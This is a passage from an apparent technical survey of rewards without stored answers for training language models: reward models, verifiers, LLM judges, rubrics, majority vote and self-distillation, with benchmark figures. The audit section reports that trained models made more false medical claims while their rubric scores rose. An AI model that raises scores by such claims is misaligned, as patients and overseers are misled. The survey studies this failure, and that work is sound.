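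Only the gap between two scores matters, so adding 10 to both changes nothing. A score of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself, and scores for different prompts are not strictly comparable. This does no harm in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. But GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, and a reward model rarely gives two responses the same score. If four of eight letters score 0.50 and the other four score 0.51, their advantages are −1 and +1, as large as if the scores had been 0 and 1. Yet the Bradley–Terry model predicts that raters would prefer the higher-scoring letters only 50.2% of the time.

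The formula also hides disagreement among raters. If 60 of 100 raters prefer letter A to letter B, the best-fitting gap is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The gap is the same whether all 100 found the letters almost equally good and leaned slightly towards A, or 60 strongly preferred A and 40 strongly preferred B, because each comparison records only which letter the rater chose.

A reward model can also accept or reject answers if a cut-off is applied to its scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of incorrect responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The incorrect responses were artificial corruptions, which may be easier to spot than a student's own mistakes.

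### Verifiers for answers and steps

A developer can build a learned verifier by collecting a model's solutions to problems with known answers, marking each solution right or wrong, and training a classifier on the labeled solutions. The classifier processes a new problem and solution in a single pass and outputs a probability that the solution is correct. Only the problems used to train it need stored answers.

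Other verifiers reason in writing before they give a verdict. A general language model can do this when prompted, without special training. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and 14 open models as judges of one another's solutions to about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. The verifiers recognized most correct solutions, but a smaller share as the problems became harder. They tended to solve the problem themselves and compare the results, so their own mistakes led them to reject correct work. On hard problems, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained such a mistake. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, verifiers rejected 49.0% of correct responses in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest.

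Whether a verifier caught a wrong solution depended mostly on which model had written it. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models often contradict themselves, while a strong model tends to carry an early mistake through an otherwise consistent solution.

This greatly affects how useful the verifier is as a filter. Suppose the student is right 60% of the time and the verifier accepts 95% of its correct solutions. If the verifier rejects 68% of the wrong ones, 82% of the solutions it accepts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of them, 63% are correct. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, call the improvement over the student's unfiltered accuracy the verifier gain. Here the gain is 22 points in the first case and 3 in the second. A verifier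 that works well early in training could therefore become almost useless as the student improves. However, Zhou and colleagues compared different models and did not follow one model through training.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, so it can reward a correct derivative and penalize the arithmetic error that follows it. People can label the steps used to train it, or a program can do so by completing the solution several times from each step and counting how often it reaches the reference answer. To score a whole solution, developers may multiply the step scores or take the lowest one. For ten steps that each have a 0.95 probability of being correct, the product is 0.60 and the lowest score is 0.95. Step labels are also hard to get right, and according to Gupta and Joshi, about 20% of those in PRM800K, a widely used set of human judgments, are wrong.

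### Rewards from token probabilities

An implicit reward model needs no separate output for its score. It computes the score from how much training has changed a language model's probabilities:

r(x, y) = β · Σ_t log [ p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) / p_0(y_t | x, y_<t) ]

Here p_0 is the model before training, p_θ is the model after training on outcomes or preferences, and β sets the scale. Each term has the same form as a token score, except that the two models have the same prompt and different weights. Training fits the score to evidence about which responses are good. But that evidence covers whole responses, so it fits the sum of the terms, and an individual term may still credit the wrong token.

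Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this sum into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the student on preference pairs, so the student is also the reward model. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, learns the log-ratios from right-or-wrong outcomes, uses them as rewards for individual tokens, and keeps updating the reward model during training. Gupta and Joshi cite PRIME for the finding that a fixed process reward model becomes less accurate as training proceeds.

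*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines why implicit reward models generalize less well than those that output a score directly. It proves that an implicit model can learn to recognize correct responses without learning to write them, which rules out one suspected reason for the gap. For example, suppose training raises the probability of a correct response from one in a billion to two in a billion and leaves a wrong response unchanged. With β = 1, the correct response scores 0.69 and the wrong one scores 0. The model now ranks them correctly, although it would almost never write the correct one.

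Rewards based on the likelihood of a reference are an intermediate case, because they need a stored answer but no program or model to check the student's answer against it. In VeriFree, the student writes its reasoning, z, and the reward is the probability that it would then give the stored answer, y\*:

R = p_S(y\* | x, z)

If the student would write the correct answer 80% of the time after a given chain of reasoning, an exact-match checker gives a reward of 1 in 80% of attempts and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives 0.8 every time, which has the same average but less noise. The averages match only if there is one correct answer and one way to write it.

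OPSD measures how the stored answer changes the probability of the student's text, whereas VeriFree measures how the student's reasoning changes the probability of the stored answer. A related method, RLPR, averages the probabilities of the reference's tokens, so that one unlikely word lowers the reward less. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of the whole answer is 0.08 and the average is 0.63. Gupta and Joshi report that RLPR's reward matched human labels on general questions with an AUC of about 0.90, compared with 0.69 for a model-based verifier and 0.61 for a rule-based one. VeriFree and RLPR still give too little credit to a correct paraphrase. They would be a poor fit for scoring letters, because even an excellent letter does little to raise the probability of a reference letter's exact words.

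### Preference judges and rubrics

A preference judge needs only instructions, so a developer can use it immediately on almost any task, including letters and travel plans. If the instructions only ask which response is better, the judge's earlier training determines what counts as better. A rubric makes the standard explicit. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program combines the verdicts:

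s = Σ_i w_i · v_i / Σ_i w_i

Here w_i is the weight of criterion i, and v_i is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Suppose a rubric for a travel plan gives a weight of 5 to staying within the budget, 3 to avoiding overlapping bookings, and 2 to including a rest day. A plan that stays within the budget and includes a rest day but has overlapping bookings scores 7/10, or 0.7. The weights matter as much as the verdicts, because this plan scores 0.7 even though the overlapping bookings may make it useless.

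*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used such scores as rewards in GRPO. It reported better results than rewards based on a single overall rating, according to *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026). Rezaei and colleagues ran the same kind of training as a comparison for a method that shows the rubric to a teacher instead. They trained four Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on medical or scientific prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-5.4 then graded the trained models' responses to new prompts against rubrics for those prompts. The average score rose by 5.9 points on two medical tests and by 4.5 points on two scientific ones. The Qwen2.5 models also wrote much longer responses after training. No experts graded the results, so the gains show only that a stronger judge, also using rubrics, gave higher scores after training.

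Running the judge takes a lot of compute. With 16 rollouts per prompt and five passes over the data, each prompt requires 80 judge calls, so the 12,519 medical prompts alone needed about a million.

Rubrics do not completely remove the need for references either, because whoever writes the criteria has to know what a good response contains, and a reference answer can help. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on HealthBench, a medical test, in which models scored 32.0 when trained with rubrics written without reference answers and 35.9 when the rubrics were based on references. They also cite a study in which a judge with a checklist predicted preferences less accurately than specialized reward models, yet the models trained with it were better. Accuracy on a fixed test evidently does not fully predict how useful a judge will be in training.

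### How often judges agree with experts

On tasks without an exact check, the usual test of a judge is its agreement with people. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, three legal experts and a judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, applied the same rubrics to responses from six models on 50 tasks. The judge agreed with an expert on 79.4% of the criteria. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.589. These two figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the criteria.

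How well a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on what it has to assess. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on questions about culture. When they scored how well a response did its task, the average correlation between a model and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 average between two people. On two more subjective sets of criteria, with the same questions, judges and people, the models reached only 58% and 66% of the human level. Even the human correlation on task quality is modest, so a judge can be almost as reliable as a second person and still predict any one person's scores poorly.

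Errors are also more common among weaker judges and on disputed criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a test on scientific rubrics that compared a weak judge's verdicts with those of a panel of leading models. The weak judge wrongly accepted 19.8% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4% of met ones. On medical rubrics, the rates were 10.3% and 6.8%. In another study, 18 judges assessed the harder half of a set of disputed criteria. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on met and unmet criteria) ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%.

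A language model judge can agree closely with human examiners on average and still systematically miss a reading that some of them hold. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) looked at essays from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules settled the issue, panels of examiners and panels of language models were equally consistent. Where the rules were silent, the examiners split between different but coherent readings, and the language models reproduced only the majority reading. Developers usually choose the judge that agrees best with the examiners' average, which makes the problem worse because it rules out any model that follows the minority reading.

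Adding judges helps less than you might expect, because they can make similar errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which nine leading models made such similar errors that their votes were worth about two independent ones.

### Majority vote

When no judge is available, a program can score responses by how well the student's answers agree. It samples many answers to a problem, treats the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to each rollout that ends with that answer. The rest of the training is ordinary GRPO.

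Rewarding answers that match the majority works better than the majority's accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which the majority answer was correct for only 37% of problems at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Wrong answers often differ from one another, so most of them don't match a wrong majority and correctly receive 0. However, the 92% figure overstates how useful the rewards are for training. Suppose all ten answers to a problem are wrong and only two of them match. Eight of the ten rewards are then correct, but training makes only the two wrongly rewarded responses more probable.

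In the same experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. Gains on this model are weak evidence that a method works, because in another study random rewards raised its accuracy on a different mathematics test by 21.4 points. Training with majority vote also tends to collapse in long runs on large datasets. Majority vote requires answers that a program can match, so it can't score letters of condolence, which will all be different.

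### Self-Verified Distillation

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tested whether a model can select its own training data by checking its own solutions. They took about 53,000 mathematics, 26,000 science and 9,000 programming questions from an existing dataset and discarded the stored answers. A Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions to each question, then put each solution through three checks.

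- Cycle consistency tests whether the solution addresses the question. The model sees only the solution and guesses what the question was. In a separate call, it decides whether the guess and the real question ask for the same thing.
- The factual check looks for false claims, calculation errors and faulty logic. Its prompt tells the model to accept a statement when it is unsure.
- The correctness check is stricter. The model works out its own solution, compares the two, and rejects anything incomplete or less than 95% correct.

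The model repeats each of the three checks five times, and a solution passes only if all 15 verdicts are positive. The student then trains by ordinary imitation on the first passing solution to each question. Cycle consistency takes two calls per repeat and the other two checks take one each, so checking all eight solutions takes 160 calls, in addition to the eight used to write them.

If the 15 verdicts were independent, requiring all of them to be positive would be a very strict filter. Even if each verdict had an 80% chance of accepting a wrong solution, only 3.5% of wrong solutions would pass. But one model gives all the verdicts on the same text, so a misconception that affects one verdict will probably affect the others. The cycle check can't help much, since a solution with an arithmetic error still shows clearly which question it answers. Lee and Liang do not report how many wrong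 solutions passed, although they could have estimated this from the discarded answers.

They measured the effect on the trained models instead. The table shows accuracy for the 4-billion-parameter model, including a version trained on its unchecked solutions.

| Test | Before training | Trained on unchecked solutions | Trained on checked solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3% | 62.3% | 69.3% |
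| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3% | 41.0% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (many subjects) | 8.5% | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 36.4% | 41.9% |

With the checks, the model gained an average of 8.4 points in mathematics, 5.6 in science and 4.2 in programming. The gains in the abstract are about twice as large because they are sums over the two tests in each subject. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 4.6, 2.7 and 5.0 points, and the 0.6-billion-parameter model gained 3.2, 4.4 and 2.1.

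The checks matter most in programming, where training on unchecked solutions made the model worse. In mathematics and science, part of the gain came from the model imitating its own solutions, right or wrong. Lee and Liang tried nine combinations of the number of solutions and the number of repeats, and only one, eight solutions with five repeats, produced the 8.4-point gain in mathematics. The others gained 1.5 to 4.4 points, compared with 2.4 for unchecked solutions.

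A single prompt asking whether the solution was correct, also repeated five times, gave a gain of 4.9 points in mathematics. The three checks therefore seem better than one, but a small change to the training data lowered the gain by just as much. The gain was also 4.9 points when the student trained on every solution that passed, instead of one per question.

Lee and Liang also ran the checks during the test. For each problem, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model wrote up to eight solutions and returned one that passed. It scored 68.0% on AIME 2026 and 45.3% on HMMT, almost the same as the trained model, but it needed up to 168 calls per problem, while the trained model needed one.

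All the test questions and most of the training questions have definite answers. The experiment shows that a model can sometimes manage without stored answers on such questions. It does not cover writing letters or travel plans, for which "95% correct" has no clear meaning.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Using a model as a judge is most attractive when judging a response is easier than writing one. In Sudoku, for example, anyone can check a finished grid by reading its rows, columns and boxes, but finding the solution may take a long search.

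Lu and colleagues tested the assumption with 37 models and nine sets of problems. Verifiers improved results most on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems. They helped less on questions about science, social science and everyday knowledge, where checking an answer can require the same fact as answering the question, such as whether a compound has a certain property. Verifiers also helped less with matrix multiplication. Freivalds' algorithm is a shortcut for checking a matrix product, although Lu and colleagues say none exists, but it helps only if the verifier uses it. The algorithm multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results.

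It is unclear whether models are better at checking factual answers than at producing them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to factual questions than at producing them. The paper argues that this result reflects facts the model had already learned well, and that models do have an advantage at checking. It also cites work on other tasks where models were better at producing answers than at checking them.

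A verifier's accuracy depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as its subject. On hard mathematics problems, Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, however good the verifier was at solving problems. On hard reasoning problems, it was below 50%, which is worse than guessing. On the hardest mathematics problems, GPT-4o was little more useful as a verifier than a 7-billion-parameter model. Newer verifiers may do better, but students have improved too, and their mistakes are harder to find.

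Nobody can measure the advantage this way for a letter or a poem, because there is no independent record of which verdicts were right. The closest substitute is how often the verdicts agree with people's judgments, and that agreement falls as the criteria become more subjective.

### When the judge and the student are the same model

A student's mistakes often come from gaps in its knowledge or habits of reasoning that a judge with the same weights shares. Lu and colleagues compared models judging their own solutions, those of models in the same family, and those of models in other families. Self-checking brought the smallest gains and checking across families the largest. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's errors.

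Training Qwen models to reason strengthened this pattern, making them better at judging other families but less useful as judges of themselves. Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work as they write, which leaves fewer errors for a separate check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions but only 1% to 2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

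This seems to conflict with Lee and Liang's results, since they improved Qwen3 models using the models' own checks. But their filter was much stricter, using 15 verdicts where Lu and colleagues used one. They also measured a different outcome, and some of their gains appeared without the checks.

The strongest evidence of shared errors comes from questions about medical images. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models of up to 8 billion parameters on five sets of these questions. Each model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and on average the models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers. Each model then judged wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. After adjustment for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds that a model would accept a wrong answer were 2.3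 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% to 90% of its own.

Hiding the answer from the judge did not solve the problem. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier attempt, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. After five rounds of revision with the verdicts as feedback, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had the judge's approval. Revision corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them.

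A more specific check, Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck, worked better. The model answers the question a second time, and any disagreement between the two answers becomes a narrow question about the image, such as whether a shadow is on the left or the right. The model answers this narrow question in a fresh context, without seeing either earlier answer, and the result decides whether the first answer stands. MirageCheck accepted wrong answers 14.6 percentage points less often than the best alternative that also hid the original answer from the judge. But it runs only when the first two answers differ, so an error that the model makes both times still passes.

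## Can criteria or critiques take the answer's place in the teacher's prompt?

A judge can turn its assessment of a letter into a reward, but a single number doesn't identify which sentences to change. Developers can instead keep the informed teacher, which scores every token, and replace the reference answer in its prompt with a rubric, a critique or a response that a judge has rated highly.

One example is HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, each with its own rubric written by physicians. In one conversation, the user has mild ear pain and some "standard ear drops" from a pharmacy. The rubric rewards a response for explaining possible causes, such as an infection or earwax, and penalizes it for recommending the drops without asking about them. Suppose the student asks about the drops with probability 0.2, and a teacher with this rubric would ask with probability 0.7. The question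 then scores log(0.7/0.2), or +1.25. A rubric can therefore support a question that a stored answer would discourage, as in the earlier example of the ambiguous date, where teachers that had seen an answer gave the clarifying question a score of −2.30.

### A rubric compared with a reference response

*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, by three researchers at Apple, tested this approach on HealthBench. They trained two Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model on 2,000 of its conversations and tested them on 2,500 others. The teacher's prompt listed the criteria for what the response should and should not do, but not the criteria's weights. In a second version, the teacher saw a reference response instead. They also trained each model with GRPO, using GPT-4.1's verdicts on the same criteria as the reward.

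Before training, they measured how much the rubric and the reference each changed the 7-billion-parameter teacher's predictions. On text the student had written, the average divergence between teacher and student was 0.33 with the rubric and 0.19 with the reference. On the reference response itself, it was 0.31 with the rubric and 1.67 with the reference. The reference therefore changes the teacher's predictions a lot, but mostly on text the student doesn't write.

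The researchers explain this by arguing that a reference concentrates the teacher's probability on one response, while a rubric spreads it over many good ones. Their measurements support the claim about the reference but not the one about the rubric. They scored 3,352 other responses that satisfied the rubrics, and the average negative log-probability per token was 1.62 with the rubric and 1.56 with the reference, so the rubric made these responses no more probable than the reference did.

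A larger divergence doesn't guarantee better training either, as the experiments on mathematics showed. The results after training are more informative, and the last two rows of the table give their range over four versions of each method. The versions differed in the direction of the divergence and in how many weights training could change.

| HealthBench score | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
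|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.9% | 26.9% | 14.1% |
| GRPO with rubric rewards | 19.3% | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| Teacher sees a reference response | 15.9–17.2% | 25.8–27.4% | 10.4–13.4% |
| Teacher sees the rubric | 20.3–21.5% | 32.4–34.7% | 19.6–21.3% |

Self-distillation with a rubric used one rollout per prompt, while GRPO used eight. The method's headline lead over GRPO, 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, comes from the Llama model, which GRPO made worse. On the smaller Qwen model, the lead was one to two points. The researchers trained each version once and treat differences below about one point as noise.

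GRPO also did unusually badly in these experiments. When Rezaei and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rubric rewards, its HealthBench score rose by 9.4 points, compared with 2.4 here, though they used about six times as many prompts, twice as many rollouts per prompt and a different judge. The Apple results suggest that putting a rubric in the teacher's prompt works well with a small amount of training, but they don't show that it would still beat GRPO in a longer run.

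The comparison with reference responses also favors rubrics, because HealthBench uses them for grading. A teacher given the rubric sees exactly what the grader will look for, while a reference response may leave some of it out. The references may also not have been very good examples by HealthBench's standard, since ordinary fine-tuning on them lowered the scores of both Qwen models, although it raised Llama's.

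References were more useful in a second experiment, which used 1,000 science questions from RubricHub. Each reference was the best of six answers by GPT-5.1. On ResearchQA, a separate test of scientific questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 57.4% before training and 57.6% after GRPO. It scored up to 64.2% when the teacher saw a reference and up to 66.6% when the teacher saw a rubric.

The benefit of the rubrics depended on whether the teacher or the student wrote the training responses. Training the student on responses the teacher wrote with the rubrics in view lowered its HealthBench score to 15.4%. Training it on its own responses with the same rubrics gave 21.5%, but its score on a separate test of following precise instructions fell by 4.6 points. Using reverse KL avoided that drop and gave a HealthBench score of 20.3%.

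### Matching GRPO without judge calls

Rezaei and colleagues call their version Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation (RGSD). A frozen teacher receives the prompt, the rubric and an instruction to satisfy the criteria without mentioning them. The loss is a capped Jensen–Shannon divergence. RGSD needs no judge calls and one rollout per prompt in each pass over the data.

Averaged over four Qwen models and two tests in each field, RGSD improved medical scores by 6.1 points and scientific scores by 4.9, while GRPO improved them by 5.9 and 4.5. These differences are too small to matter, and some individual results favored RGSD and others GRPO. On HealthBench, for instance, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained 3.4 points with GRPO and nothing with RGSD.

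GRPO improved when Rezaei and colleagues replaced its judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the stronger gpt-oss-120b. It then roughly matched RGSD on medical prompts (36.7% vs. 36.8%) and beat it on scientific ones (39.2% vs. 35.9%). RGSD has no equivalent upgrade because its teacher is a copy of the untrained student.

That teacher can use a rubric. Putting the rubric in the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's score on medical responses from 33% to 78%. Across the four models, RGSD students recovered only about 20% of this kind of improvement on medical prompts and 11% on scientific ones, as the averaging result for informed teachers would suggest. A student cannot tell which criteria are in a hidden rubric, so it can learn only the advice that many rubrics share, such as asking for missing details or saying when to see a doctor.

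For models that reason at length before answering, Rezaei and colleagues trained only on the final response. A teacher with a rubric may refer to it while reasoning, as teachers with solutions do. Leaving the reasoning out of training raised scores by 2 to 4 points.

*RISED* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents. Its teacher receives descriptions of up to six desirable behaviours, three from the student's own attempt and three from the whole group of attempts at the task. Descriptions of undesirable behaviour instead influence how the student samples its attempts.

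### Rubrics written from the question alone

Writing a rubric for every prompt takes expert time. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, trained a model to write the rubrics. Their method, Rubric-Conditioned Self-Distillation, uses an informed teacher twice.

In the first stage, which uses about 10,000 examples, a rubric generator sees only the question and writes a list of criteria. It learns to match the token probabilities of a teacher that also sees the reference answer. In the second stage, the student answers questions from a set of about 30,000, while its teacher sees a generated rubric instead of the reference answer. However, the generator that wrote the rubric has already learned from reference answers.

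Gu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on six sets of questions, mostly scientific. Three sets have definite answers, and three use rubrics for grading. The researchers also replaced the learned rubrics with deliberately poor ones.

| What the teacher saw besides the question | Average score |
|---|---|
| The learned rubric | 70.6 |
| Half of the learned rubric | 70.2 |
| A rubric for another question | 70.0 |
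| The same generic rubric for every question | 69.9 |
| Half of the right rubric and half of another | 69.9 |
| The reference answer (OPSD) | 69.7 |
| *The untrained model, for comparison* | *65.9* |

A rubric for the wrong question raised the score by 4.1 points, compared with 4.7 for the right one. On the three tests graded by rubrics, the gains were 6.7 and 7.3 points. Results with unrelated mathematics solutions were very similar, so the content of the criteria can explain little of the gain. GRPO with rubric rewards reached 69.6, only one point below the method's overall score.

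In the method Gu and colleagues describe, the teacher is not given a reference answer, yet they suggest that it makes up for a bad rubric by using one. If it were given one, the experiment would no longer test whether a rubric can replace the answer.

Ding and Zhang (2026) offer another possible explanation in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*. They found many unreliable scores in ordinary on-policy distillation, where the teacher is a separate model, but removing those scores from training made little difference to how well students did. A method with no teacher, which only penalized some of the student's improbable tokens, did even better. Some of the benefit of these methods may therefore come from training a model on its own text with almost any reasonable signal.

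The HealthBench experiments and those by Rezaei and colleagues compare the right rubric with references, rewards or no training, so they can't separate the effect of particular criteria from the effect of a prompt that asks for a thorough, careful response. A rubric from another conversation would be a useful control there too.

Training the rubric generator made little difference. The student averaged 69.9 when the untrained 8-billion-parameter model wrote the rubrics and 70.7 when an untrained 14-billion-parameter model wrote them.

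A rubric can also contain the answer. One reference rubric in the paper, for a problem about neutralizing soda lime with acid, requires the response to state the correct volume, 133.04 cm³, so a teacher with this rubric has seen the answer. The learned rubric for the same problem asks for an accurate volume without giving it.

Another learned rubric contains a false criterion. The question is how the number of phonons (quanta of vibration in a crystal) at a given frequency depends on temperature. Under an "essential" criterion, the response must emphasize an inverse relationship, but according to the formula in the same rubric, the number rises with temperature. Gu and colleagues criticize this rubric for repeating itself but don't mention the error, and nothing in the training procedure would catch it.

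### Where the judge remains

RGSD removes the judge from the training loop, but judges still influence the results. Rezaei and colleagues tested each model every 50 steps and reported the version that GPT-5.4 scored highest on RubricHub. The Apple researchers chose their final models by GPT-4.1's scores on 500 held-out conversations. Language models also graded the final responses in all three studies.

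| Study | Who or what wrote the training rubrics | Rubrics used in the test | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, health | Physicians | The same benchmark, other conversations | GPT-4.1 |
| The same paper, science | An automated process (RubricHub) | ResearchQA, based on survey articles | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Rezaei and colleagues | An automated process (RubricHub) | RubricHub, HealthBench and ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 |
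| Gu and colleagues | A trained generator | RaR-Science, RubricHub and ResearchQA | GPT-4.1-mini |

The physicians supplied criteria for HealthBench but did not assess the trained models' responses. A student can satisfy more criteria without becoming more useful to a patient, and these scores would not show this. The best check is Gu and colleagues' results on tests with definite answers, which don't depend on a judge's opinion. The average on those tests was 73.3% before training, 74.1% with OPSD and 75.4% with learned rubrics.

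The teacher also has to do some of a judge's work. A criterion such as "gives the correct dose" helps only if the teacher can identify the correct dose. The teacher is a copy of the student, so if the student tends to give the wrong dose, the teacher may well favour it too, while a separate judge could catch the mistake.

An audit by Rezaei and colleagues suggests this is a real problem. They had a language model list the medical claims in responses to 300 HealthBench prompts and check each one.

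| Qwen2.5-7B | Claims per response | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.8 | 30.5% |
| After RGSD | 25.8 | 35.1% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 45.1% |

The figures imply about five false claims per response before training, nine after RGSD and 17 after GRPO. Rezaei and colleagues emphasize that RGSD did less damage than GRPO, but false claims increased with both methods even as rubric scores rose. Removing the judge from training therefore made the increase smaller but didn't prevent it. The audit relied on a language model, so its exact percentages may be wrong.

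### Critiques of the student's attempt

A rubric lists what any good response to a prompt should contain, while a critique can address what the student wrote. Rezaei and colleagues note that the prompt for SDPO's teacher can include a judge's critique instead of an error message. If the student wrote a letter of condolence, for example, the judge might comment that the second paragraph is mostly about the sender. Given this comment, the teacher could lower the probability of that paragraph's tokens and leave the rest unchanged.

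Comparisons on mathematics suggest that scoring the original attempt may not be the best use of a critique. *MulFeRL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods that learn from written feedback. Its own method uses reinforcement learning without an informed teacher. The student makes eight attempts at a problem. If all eight fail, another model summarizes what went wrong and how to fix it, and the student makes eight new attempts with this feedback in view. The student can retry this way twice.

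If some of the new attempts reach the right answer and others don't, training uses ordinary GRPO. If all of them succeed, their rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to learn from, so training instead makes the new attempts more likely relative to the earlier failures. If all of them fail, training skips the problem. A critique therefore influences the student only if it leads to a correct answer.

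The table shows a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average accuracy on eight sets of mathematics, science and general reasoning questions. GRPO, which used no feedback, reached 61.2%. Critique-GRPO is an earlier method that also has the student revise its attempts.

| Who wrote the feedback | SDPO | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 57.9% | 58.2% | 61.3% |
| The untrained student model | 60.1% | 61.4% | 65.6% |
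| GPT-4o-mini | 60.8% | 62.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 63.7% | 68.4% |

Even with GPT-4o's feedback, SDPO was only 0.3 points ahead of GRPO, and with weaker critics it was behind. On a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, SDPO with GPT-4o's feedback scored 38.8%, GRPO 39.6% and MulFeRL 46.3%. But MulFeRL was allowed up to three times as many attempts at the hardest problems, and it took longer to train. It also needs a way to check answers, so it can't be used for letters without a judge.

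These results are less favourable to critiques in the teacher's prompt than the logic-puzzle experiments by Maniparambil and colleagues, where adding a critique helped by a few points. In those experiments, the teacher's scores modified a reward based on the correct answer, whereas SDPO trains the student to imitate the teacher. SDPO with critiques also risks the circular feedback that Nguyen and colleagues tested for, in which a critique only describes the attempt it is used to score.

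### Reflection and retry

The student model can also produce the teacher's extra information by trying again. In Tang, Li and Yu's *ReTeach* (2026), when a rollout fails, the teacher reads all the attempts so far, writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries the problem again. It repeats this until an attempt succeeds or it has used up its retries, normally two.

The teacher then scores the student's original rollout. The teacher's prompt contains the failed attempts and the last reflection, but not the successful attempt. Training uses separate weights for rollouts that were correct from the start, those that led to a successful retry, and those that never led to one.

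On six tests of mathematics, science and tool use, Qwen3-8B averaged 61.9% before training, 64.1% after GRPO and 65.5% after ReTeach, with three runs per method. On the three mathematics competitions, ReTeach reached 65.6% and OPSD 63.8%, although OPSD's teacher was given worked solutions.

On physics questions, the student scored 59.8% before training, 64.2% with the full method and 62.9% when the teacher's prompt contained only the failed attempts, so most of the improvement remained without the written reflection. This is surprising, because one of those attempts is the text that the teacher scores, and including it had lowered accuracy in SDPO. Tang and colleagues kept that attempt in the prompt when they removed the reflection, so their test can't show whether including the attempt helps or hurts.

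Accuracy rose only slightly with more retries, from 63.5% with one to 64.2% with two and 64.4% with three. ReTeach hides the answer from the teacher, but a program still needs it to check whether an attempt has succeeded.

The check can also be too strict. In the tool-use tasks, many attempts marked as failures got every required setting right and differed from the stored answer only in optional ones. Giving failed attempts a small weight in training helped on those tasks but not consistently on others.

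### A reference chosen by vote

*On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also omits the check. In its method, U-OPSD, the student writes several responses to a problem and a program finds the most common final answer. If at least half of the responses give that answer, the longest of those goes into the teacher's prompt as if it were a reference solution. The student then trains on the responses that gave other answers. Problems where no answer reaches half, or where all the responses agree, provide no training signal.

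With thinking mode off, U-OPSD raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by 8.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 10.7 points for the 8-billion one, which was 3.2 and 2.3 points more than OPSD with correct solutions. With thinking mode on, it gained about two points, beating OPSD by 0.9 points on the smaller model and matching it on the larger one. U-OPSD also did better than earlier methods that use a model's agreement or confidence as a reward.

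U-OPSD's results do not show that a majority vote is as good as knowing the answer, because unrelated solutions also matched or beat the right ones in the experiments by Ichihara and colleagues. U-OPSD also used OPSD's released code and settings, so its runs without thinking mode may share the extremely small cap that makes those experiments hard to interpret.

The vote can also train the student away from correct responses. Suppose five of eight responses to the derivative problem end in 17 and three end in the correct answer, 14. The teacher sees a solution that ends in 17, and the student trains only on the three correct responses, which the teacher scores as if they were wrong.

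*Learning from Consensus and Disagreement* (2026) tries to limit such damage by using the uncertainty among the responses to restrain training. *Neuron-Aware Data Selection for Annotation-Free LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) also avoids labels, by building the teacher's prompt from unlabelled material in the subject.

### A reference chosen by a judge

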